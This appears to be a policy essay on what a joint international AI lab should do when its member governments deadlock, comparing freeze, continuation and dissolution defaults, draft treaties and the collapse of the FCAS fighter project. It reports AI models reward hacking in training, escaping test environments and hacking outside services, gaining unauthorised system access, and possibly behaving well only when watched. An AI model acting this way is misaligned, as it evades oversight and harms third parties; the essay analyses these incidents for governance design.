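A freeze does limited damage to a training run in progress because engineers regularly save checkpoints, or copies of the partly trained model, and can resume from one later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The model had shown signs of reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task.

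Letting a training run finish can be risky because a model can cause harm before anyone deploys it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a powerful enough model could escape or manipulate its overseers during training, and that thieves could steal a model even if only the lab's staff use it.

If a freeze covered only new models, the lab could still make an old one much more capable through post-training, the further training that turns a newly trained model into a useful one. But banning all post-training would stop engineers from repairing a deployed model that had started helping criminals. The charter could allow small repairs and limit the computing power used for each.

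Internal use is the easiest activity to overlook. If the members cannot agree to deploy a new model, the lab's researchers might still use it to write code, run experiments and design its successor. A lab can stop internal use separately from deployment. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused access to an internal model that behaved in unwanted ways, then restored access under monitoring after building new tests and safeguards.

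AI agents need particular attention because they can keep working after the members stop agreeing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a lab can stop some of these activities and continue the rest. Most of their pauses followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked five services, including the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during outside tests.

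| Company and time | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks and scoring systems it used for RL | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | The riskier RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
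| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly inside the company; outside tests had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

OpenAI kept its customer products and smaller training runs going during the summer pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. They prioritized moving safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) to more secure systems.

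But the summer's incidents also show that "safety work continues" is too simple a default. The models in Anthropic's three incidents were undergoing security tests with some of their usual safeguards off, so Anthropic paused such tests while it improved their isolation and monitoring. A joint lab's charter could let testing continue in sealed systems but require separate approval for any test with internet access.

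OpenAI also adopted a default for individual incidents. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A joint lab should give its staff the same power, since no board of governments could meet that quickly.

The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that these pauses were limited, and neither company stopped everything. Each company also had a single management that chose what to stop and when to restart. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her view, cautioned that nothing guaranteed the companies would do so.

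A joint lab would find it harder to decide when a pause had lasted long enough. OpenAI ended an 11-day pause in training on 1 October, after teams of its own AI agents had tried to escape from its systems and engineers had fixed the weaknesses they found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the example lab, A might accept a report that the weaknesses were fixed while B and C demanded outside confirmation, and an 11-day pause could stretch to months. Outside confirmation also takes time. In October the research groups METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security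 overhaul* (2026).

A lab under a single management can also abandon a default it set for itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. A default set by treaty would be harder to abandon, because the members would have to amend the treaty together.

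### What the draft charters do after a failed vote

Plans for international AI bodies contain more rules on how members vote than on what happens if a vote fails. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the fullest provisions for a failed vote. The agreement would restrict AI training worldwide without creating a joint lab, but the United States and China, the first two members of its council, could deadlock much as a joint lab's members could.

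The council acts by consensus, so a proposed change fails without it. Since the agreement already bans the largest training runs, deadlock leaves this freeze in place. The limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) for a new run and a tenth of that for post-training an existing model. Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, so either country can block a run. Existing AI services can continue.

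The director-general can change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either China or the United States can block approval. Suppose engineers discover a method that makes training ten times as efficient, and the director-general lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If either country withholds its consent, the limit returns to 10²⁴ on day 31, even though the new method still exists. This rule keeps an unelected official from rewriting the treaty, but it also lets one government end an emergency safeguard by doing nothing.

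The draft has two other gaps. The agreement's technical body can pause a run that shows worrying behaviour, but each council member can veto the body's decisions, so the country hosting the run could apparently cancel the pause. The council must also adopt the budget by consensus, and the article on its powers does not provide for a provisional budget, so a disagreement over money could leave the inspectors unpaid.

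Forethought's draft treaty, by the philosopher William MacAskill, requires two thirds of the votes to deploy a model. If the vote fails, the model presumably stays undeployed, but the draft does not define deployment. The United States could argue that letting the lab's own researchers use the model is an ordinary decision, which it can take alone with its 52 percent of the votes.

The draft also requires development to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for building more capable models. The policy needs two thirds of the votes, but the draft has no rule for what happens if it falls short. Smaller members could reasonably argue that no development can start without a policy. The United States could answer that starting a run needs only a simple majority, and that without a policy there are no conditions to meet. The founders could prevent this dispute by writing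 a first policy into the treaty and keeping it in force until two thirds of the votes approve a replacement.

Even the two-thirds rule may give less protection than it appears to. Companies can buy up to 23 percent of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States' 52 percent of all shares would be about 68 percent of the voting shares, enough to pass major decisions alone. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty text omits that condition.

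The plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. It does not specify whether one member could use a switch alone or who could turn the machines back on. A kill switch is also a crude way to impose a freeze, because it could shut down hospital services and security monitoring along with a training run.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, would require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. It suggests a possible tie-breaking seat for the European Commission, but one extra vote may not be enough to reach a supermajority. The governance chapter has no rule for what happens when a major vote fails. Existing work would probably continue, because the lab's executive director would control daily operations.

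They do propose a plan with triggers agreed in advance. For example, if a model passed a specified level of ability, the lab would tighten its security or add oversight. This could reduce the number of emergency votes, but the member states and the director must first approve the plan, and a deadlock over it would leave the lab with no triggers.

The Multinational AGI Consortium, a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. If its default in a deadlock were a freeze, the most advanced development would stop everywhere, provided other states obeyed the ban.

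### Europe's new lab and its missing rules

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) will soon need rules of this kind. France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched it on 2 December 2026. Libnanews reports that private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised about €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering whether to contribute 100 million processor-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously.

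Under the plan, the states would pool their computing power in a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint projects. The consortium would own shares in a separate non-profit company, which would hire the researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. If the states deadlocked, the company could probably keep working until its money or computing time ran out.

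EU law leaves most of the details to the founders. The 2022 decision that created EDICs requires each consortium to have a director and an assembly of members with full powers, including over the budget. The European Commission takes part without a vote, but it can veto decisions on work financed by centrally managed EU programmes. The consortium's statutes must set out the members' voting rights, how long the consortium lasts and how to wind it up. Winding up begins with a decision of the assembly, so members too divided to run the consortium might also be unable to close it.

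The statutes should therefore include a rule for allocating computing time if the assembly cannot agree on the next year's shares. They should also provide for new members, since the consortium will be open to other states, according to *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję* in the Polish newspaper Super Express. The founders have not yet announced the licences for the lab's models or their weights. If they leave the licences to a later vote, they will need to specify whether the weights stay private until one passes.

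### The case for a freeze

The best argument for a freeze is that members can lift it later but may be unable to undo a disaster. Scher and colleagues fear that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand. They compare this with a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

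Suppose the members would lose 1,000 in a disaster and 2 from a 30-day pause, and tests during the pause would catch half of all dangerous models. If the chance of disaster without a pause is *p*, the pause prevents an expected loss of 500*p*. It is worthwhile when 500*p* is more than 2, so when *p* is above 0.4 percent.

If A puts the chance at 0.1 percent and B puts it at 2 percent, the pause would save only 0.5 by A's estimate but 10 by B's, so A will oppose it and B will insist on it. Both are reasoning correctly from their own estimates, and when they cannot agree, the default determines whose estimate the lab acts on. A freeze favours the more worried member, which seems right when the possible harm is permanent.

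The example also shows that a pause helps only if it reduces the risk. If the freeze stops the safety tests as well, the lab catches no dangerous models, and the members would lose 2 and face the same risk a month later.

An open-ended freeze is harder to defend because C would have no reason to help design a test that could end it. The members can discourage such stalling by agreeing in advance on what the lab must show before it resumes. If they cannot agree on any test, they probably disagree about whether to build the model at all.

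### The case for continuing

Continuing by default upholds the last decision that won enough votes. If two thirds of the members approved a run after a full debate, it is odd for a later tie to cancel it. Under a freeze, members who lost the first vote can try again at every checkpoint, and they only need to block the others once to stop the run.

Rivals strengthen the argument. A freeze inside one lab does not stop anyone outside it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. (This matters much less if the members ban outside training, as in Forethought's plan.)

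A freeze can also let one member extract concessions from the others. Suppose the lab's service to members stops unless two-thirds of the vote renews it each year. B's hospitals use the lab's model, while A has a good national model. A can threaten to withhold its 50 percent of the vote, cutting off B's hospitals, unless it gets a larger training run. A could not make this threat if the service continued automatically.

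This is a very good argument for continuing the service, but a weaker one for continuing the run. The members approved the run with the information they had at the time, and safety tests during training are meant to give them a chance to change their minds. If the half-trained model tries to escape from its test environment, the old vote is poor evidence of what the members want now.

Continuing by default also changes more at an AI lab than at most organisations. A dam that keeps operating is much the same a year later, but a lab that lets its newest model carry out research for a year may end up with a far more capable system, even though the members approved nothing new.

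### The case for dissolution

Dissolution puts pressure on every member to agree. C may be happy to wait under a freeze, and A may be happy to wait under continuation, but both stand to lose their share of a joint project if the lab will close on a set date. Dissolution also prevents the lab from running for years under managers whom the members can no longer control. Governments that cannot appoint a director or pass a budget are probably unfit to supervise a dangerous model together.

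But the threat does not affect the members equally. A has a stronger national programme, so it could demand larger concessions from B and C as the date approached. Some staff would also leave before then, including people the lab needed to close safely.

If the threat failed, the members could end up with three successor programmes, each with its own copy of the weights and no joint safety board. B and C might have opposed a training run because it was too fast, and A could then train the same model alone. Dissolution is also hard to reverse, so it is a strange response to a disagreement over one run.

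Dissolution makes more sense as the last step after a general breakdown. A charter could trigger an orderly closure if the members went a full year without passing a budget or appointing a director. A survival clause would still have to protect the model weights after the lab closed.

### One disputed run under four defaults

Suppose the example lab's members approve a 90-day training run that costs €3.6 billion, or €40 million a day. On day 30, a test shows that the unfinished model has tried to get around the limits of its test environment. A thinks engineers can fix this while training continues. B and C want to stop the run for a month of tests. The vote is 50 to 50, so neither side has two thirds.

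The lab still has to pay for its staff and reserved computers when the run stops. If stopping therefore saves only a quarter of the daily cost, each idle day costs €30 million. The fourth row shows a mixed default, which stops the run for 30 days of tests and lets it resume if the model passes.

| Default | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | The run stops | Still stopped, at a cost of €900m | Still stopped, at a cost of €1.8bn |
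| Continuation | The run goes on | Two thirds complete | Complete |
| Dissolution after 30 days | The run stops | The lab closes | A may have continued the run alone |
| Mixed | The run stops and tests begin | The run resumes if the model passes | Two thirds complete if it passed |

Under the freeze, A needs to win over only one of the others. B is the likelier partner, because C is content to wait. A might offer B a say in designing the tests, and the two could restart the run with 80 percent of the votes. If B also refused, the run could stay stopped indefinitely.

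Letting the run continue by default shifts the pressure to B and C. They lose leverage every day, because they can no longer stop the run once it ends on day 90. A can prolong the talks for 60 days while training continues. B and C could still refuse to deploy the finished model, leaving the lab with a €3.6 billion product it could not release. If the charter did not cover internal use, A might then press the lab's researchers to use the model to build the next one.

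If the default is dissolution, the outcome depends on who can finish the run alone. If A hosts the computers and has a copy of the checkpoint, it can resume on day 60 at the old speed. By day 90 the model would be two thirds complete, as far along as under the mixed default, but B and C would have no right to inspect it and A would not have to wait for the tests. A therefore has little reason to compromise before the lab closes.

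The mixed default would treat the lab's activities differently from day 30.

| Activity | Default | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed run | Stops for 30 days of tests | Resumes if the model passes; otherwise needs two thirds |
| New runs | Not allowed | A two-thirds vote |
| Post-training | Small repairs to models in service only | The safety officer's written approval for each |
| Internal use | Models the members had already approved; agents stop when their permission expires | A two-thirds vote |
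| Service to members | Continues on the same terms | The safety officer can suspend it briefly after a serious fault |
| Safety tests | Continue in sealed systems | Tests with internet access need separate approval |
| Security and custody of weights | Continue without an end date | Deletion needs every member's consent |

Under this arrangement, A loses a month, which costs up to €900 million, though the testers can use some of the idle computers. B and C get their tests but cannot keep the run stopped if the model passes. A has a reason to help the testers finish quickly, and C cannot freeze the run indefinitely by refusing to vote.

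As with any expert ruling, the members must choose the tests and the testers before a dispute begins. The charter also needs a rule for unclear results, which are likely because a model may behave well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. Counting an unclear result as a failure puts the burden of the uncertainty on A, while counting it as a pass exposes everyone to the risk. If the model has already tried to get around its limits, counting it as a failure seems safer, but the founders could allow the testers one 15-day extension so that a run does not stay stopped merely because they needed another week.

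## How long deadlock pushes members towards national programmes

A good default can keep a lab safe during a deadlock, but it cannot stop members from turning to national programmes instead of waiting. While a training run is paused, each government can compare its share of the joint lab with what it could build alone, and a national programme looks better the longer the government expects the deadlock to last.

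### When leaving beats staying

Suppose B's share of a working lab is worth 30 to it, and a national programme started today would be worth 18. B's discount factor is 0.9 a quarter, so a benefit that arrives three months late loses a tenth of its value. If B expects the deadlock to last *n* quarters, staying is worth 30 × 0.9ⁿ. That comes to 19.7 if B expects to wait four quarters, so it stays, but only 17.7 if it expects to wait five, so it does better by leaving now.

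A member deciding whether to leave should consider only how much longer the deadlock will last. It should stay if it has already lost a year but expects a settlement next month, and leave if it is sure on the first day that the deadlock will last five quarters. Usually nobody knows how long a deadlock will last. If the chance of a settlement is the same every quarter, *p*, staying is worth 30 × 0.9*p* / (0.1 + 0.9*p*). This equals 18 when *p* is one in six, so B should stay as long as it thinks the chance is higher than that. A long deadlock drives members out mainly because each failed meeting lowers their estimate of *p*.

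The others can also offer B a larger share to wait. If they raised its share from 30 to 36, leaving would be better for B only from the seventh quarter. In Rubinstein's model, two well-informed sides would make such a deal immediately, but governments often misjudge how close a partner is to leaving.

### Fear of being left behind

B also has to consider whether A or C will leave first. Suppose the lab collapses if either does, and B then has to start its national programme late. The table shows what staying is worth to B at different levels of this risk.

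| Quarters of deadlock | Nobody else will leave | 10% risk each quarter | 30% risk each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 22.6 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 21.9 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 17.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 14.8 |

Leaving is worth 18 throughout. A 10 percent risk makes leaving the better choice from the fourth quarter instead of the fifth, and a 30 percent risk does so from the third. The fear can be self-fulfilling, as in a bank run. If B starts hiring for a national programme because it distrusts A, A has more reason to do the same.

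Secret preparation is worse, because it can make a member want the deadlock to continue. Suppose A's share of the lab is worth 50 to it and its own programme would be worth 40 today. If A could prepare for four quarters while the joint lab made no progress, it might launch a programme worth 80, because B and C would have nothing to match it. Discounted over a year, 80 is worth 52.5 now, slightly more than the 50 A would get from settling today. A would then keep attending meetings but turn down compromises. A freeze helps A get ahead, since it stops the lab's researchers but not A's own.

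### How FCAS fell apart

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The three countries planned a new fighter jet, drones to fly with it and a secure network, or "combat cloud", to connect them. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) puts the cost at €100 billion.

The French company Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus was to lead work on the drones and the cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* (2026). When Spain joined, Airbus came to represent two of the three countries on the fighter. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, insisted on "a real leader" who could decide the aircraft's shape and judge subcontractors, according to Defense News' *French-German fighter program on life support as Dassault blames Airbus* (2026). The German side answered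 that existing agreements gave the companies equal roles, according to Bluewin's *Franco-German fighter jet project fails* (2026).

Each side therefore claimed to be defending the original deal. FlightGlobal's *Dassault chief Trappier attacks ‘aggressive’ Airbus* (2026) quotes Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, as saying that the partners had different expectations of "what leadership means". Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, later said that the founders had given too little attention to organisation and contracts. He also denied that governments were to blame, which is hard to accept if governments approved those contracts.

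The countries also disagreed about what they needed. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany, unlike France, did not currently need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. President Emmanuel Macron's office replied that the project had included France's nuclear role from the start, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). Airbus offered to support two separate fighters within FCAS, but neither Dassault nor the French government wanted that.

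Both sides' alternatives were uncertain. A consultant quoted in Boursorama's *Avion de combat européen* (2026) thought that Dassault had the technical advantage and Germany the financial one. Trappier said Dassault could build a fighter alone for well under €50 billion. That figure deserves some suspicion, because a company that wants better terms has a reason to understate the cost of its alternative. A financial analyst doubted that any single European country could afford a fighter, and Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus, said that Germany had not developed one alone since the Second World War.

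After postponing the decision several times, Merz and Macron agreed in early June to abandon the joint fighter. Rinke reports that they kept the combat cloud partly so that Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead. The cloud is still useful, since French and German aircraft may have to fight together. Members of an AI lab could similarly stop training models together but keep a joint team for safety tests and incident reports.

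### Where France and Germany stood in late 2026

In October the head of the French air force, Jérôme Bellanger, told parliament that France would build its next fighter as a national programme. Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that the fighter must carry a new nuclear missile in 2050, so France wants it flying conventional missions by 2040. France would accept foreign partners only if the fighter did not depend on them.

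Germany had no comparable plan. Pistorius said German industry could not manage such a project alone, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). Germany could join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, but this would require the members' consent and perhaps a long renegotiation. Alternatively, Airbus could lead a new project with other European partners. Pistorius expected a decision by the end of March 2027. Germany was already receiving American F-35s to replace one of its older jets.

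Merz proposed ending the joint fighter, while France said publicly that it wanted to continue. The exit calculation suggests that France should have left first, because its national programme was better than Germany's. Germany seems to have given up because the joint fighter was no longer worth much to it. In B's calculation, the value of the joint project (30) had fallen, while the value of the national programme (18) had not necessarily risen.

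*The Death of FCAS*, an article in the opinion newsletter The French Dispatch, argues that Germany and Airbus had prepared a replacement while they blamed France for the deadlock. Airbus did launch a group with seven German companies in June. But Airbus had openly backed a second fighter since February, and the replacement can't have been far advanced, because Germany was still choosing between partners in November. The members of an AI lab would find it just as hard to tell a secret plan to leave from a sensible precaution.

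France also lost fairly little by leaving. Its defence minister told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested would help France continue work on a fighter, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. She had an obvious reason to say this, but engineers do keep what they learn. This would be even more true of an AI lab, whose main products are knowledge and files.

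### France's earlier departure

Dassault left a European fighter project in 1985 and built the Rafale, while Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain continued with what became the Eurofighter. According to Panorama's *Nuovi caccia francesi, Germania fuori dai giochi* (2026), the first Eurofighter prototype flew only in 1994 and the aircraft entered service in 2003, 18 years after the split. In the magazine's view, these delays partly justify France's preference for working alone.

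Leaving the joint project that became the Eurofighter did not get France a fighter much sooner, since the Rafale also entered service only in the early 2000s. But it did get France a fighter that suited its aircraft carrier and that it fully controlled. The four remaining countries could carry on because they had enough money and experienced companies. FCAS depended on two main companies, so its fighter could not survive their separation. A joint AI lab is more likely to survive a departure if no single member supplies something that the others cannot replace.

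### Dormant organisations and departing members

Members do not always leave an organisation that has stopped working. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) sorted international economic organisations from 1950 onwards by what they actually did.

| Condition | What it means | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Meets at least once a year and makes some progress on its goals | about 52% |
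| Zombie | Still operates fairly regularly, but makes little progress | about 38% |
| Dead | Exists on paper, but never meets and has no visible activity | about 10% |

A procedural dispute alone can make an organisation dormant. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic organisation in North Africa, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president. According to Gray, it did not meet in full again until 2012.

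Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and let them act independently. The connection probably runs both ways, since talented people avoid organisations that achieve nothing. Trade bodies are only loosely comparable to an AI lab, but staff could matter even more to the lab, because private companies would compete for its researchers. A deadlocked lab might still have its building, its annual meeting and all its member governments after the people who could train a frontier model had moved to national programmes.

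Formal withdrawals are also common. States announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organisations between 1913 and 2022 (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). Their earlier research found that the two main predictors of withdrawal were a shift in a state's preferences away from those of the other members and earlier withdrawals by other states. The first resembles Germany's position in FCAS, and the second B's fear that A or C will leave. Nationalism did not predict withdrawal between 1975 and 2014. Nor did states often leave because they thought an organisation no longer served its purpose, which may help explain why so many zombie organisations survive.

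The 2024 study examined what happened to organisations after members withdrew, using data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020. On average, a withdrawal did not make an organisation more likely to die, and even several withdrawals had no strong effect. The departure of a founding member did increase the risk, but organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. Case studies suggest that the remaining members sometimes united or made reforms, and that the powerful state sometimes came back.

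These averages are less reassuring for a new AI lab, whose members would all be founders at first. Other research that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas review finds that small and young organisations are more likely to die. Under the study's definition, an organisation with fewer than three member states is dead, so the three-member example lab would meet that definition as soon as one member left. In practice the remaining two might carry on, but they would have all the problems of a two-member body.

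### How long a frozen lab keeps its lead

A lead in AI is usually measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. In late 2025 it estimated that models with freely available weights were about three months behind the frontier. Both estimates rely largely on benchmark scores, which may make the trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are, and the gaps may have changed since.

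If a lab stops improving its models and its followers keep their pace, a seven-month lead lasts seven months. After the five quarters (15 months) in B's calculation, the lab would be eight months behind. Even a lab that began a year ahead would be three months behind.

This makes waiting less worthwhile. If the loss of the lead reduced B's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 a quarter, leaving would be the better choice from the third quarter. But the lab might recover some of the lost time after a settlement, because copying a method that rivals have shown to work is easier than inventing it. Researchers who spent the freeze on safety tests or better training methods would also have that work to build on.

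The pressure to settle also depends on who the followers are. If they are outside the lab, every member loses from the delay and so has a reason to settle. Europe's EFAI is in this position, since the leading developers are American and Chinese. If the closest rival is a company in A, a freeze moves the lead from the joint lab to A. B and C would then be under pressure to settle on A's terms, while A would lose little by waiting.

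### Can the founders make members stay?

A ban on training outside the joint project should, in principle, keep members from running rival programmes. Forethought's draft treaty lets a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only if the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The project can change the limit as methods improve, but in the example lab this might need two thirds of the votes. A deadlock would then leave the old limit in place while training runs below it became more capable.

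The ban also needs a penalty for members that leave. Forethought proposes excluding countries that train frontier models without permission from all AI-related trade. That could be severe for a small state that imports its chips. The threat would be much less credible against the United States, because the other members would lose access to American chips and cloud services.

Splitting the computers between countries makes it harder for a member to leave with a working lab. Forethought proposes that half the project's computers stand in the United States and half in other founding countries, and that two thirds of the founders (six, if there are nine) must agree before anyone can decrypt the model weights. If the United States left, it could not take the weights with it, but it could seize the computers on its soil. If the computing power used for frontier training runs triples every year,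 having half as much would put it about seven and a half months behind. A large member could probably accept that setback, so the lab's members would depend on each other less than the space station's partners did.

The founders could also charge members for leaving, for instance by keeping a deposit. With a charge of 5, B's national programme would be worth only 13 to it, and B would leave from the eighth quarter instead of the fifth. Negotiators would have nine more months, but C might use that time to block more decisions, since B's threat to leave would be weaker. If the charge is too high, members may stay in a lab that does nothing, like the zombie organisations in Gray's study.

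Verification can reduce the fear of being left behind. If inspections of large data centres lowered B's estimate of the risk from 30 percent a quarter to 10, B would stay through a three-quarter deadlock that would otherwise drive it out. Inspectors are less likely to notice A recruiting researchers or negotiating with a chip supplier than building a large data centre. A charter could require members to report such work and let each of them keep a small national programme openly. This would give every member a better alternative to the lab, but members would have less reason to imagine that others were doing something worse.

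### Why members may need a way out

Making exit difficult has a serious drawback: it weakens the threat to leave, which can restrain a bad majority. If A and C planned to use the lab's models against B's interests, B would want to be able to take its money, engineers and computers elsewhere. Threats can work without anyone leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite Donald Trump's threat to leave the North American trade agreement, which led to a new agreement.

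The argument matters more if the lab might become extremely powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI gains such a large advantage that it becomes a world government in practice. The paper therefore favours a project run by several governments, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Their opposition will be more effective if they can withdraw something the project needs.

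But exit is a weak check on A if B leaves with nothing. Unless the charter reassigned B's votes, B's departure would remove the main obstacle to A and let it pass major decisions alone. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in 1970: when the most dissatisfied members can leave easily, an organisation may lose the people most likely to demand improvements. Exit is also a weak check once the lab has a decisive lead, because B could no longer build a rival in time.

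A credible threat can itself be dangerous. Forethought suggests that other democracies could gain influence over the United States by threatening to build their own AGI programme, an "Airbus for AGI". They might also threaten to cut corners on safety or sell model weights to China. Such threats might win better terms, but carrying them out would create the race that a joint lab is meant to prevent.

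Founders could let members leave but make the process slow and visible. A member might have to give six months' notice. During that time, inspectors would stay in its data centres and it could not start a frontier training run. It could keep access to the lab's existing models, but not a copy of the weights. Its votes would go to a neutral trustee, as they could after a buyout. Six months would give the other members time to make a better offer without trapping B for years in a lab it no longer trusted.
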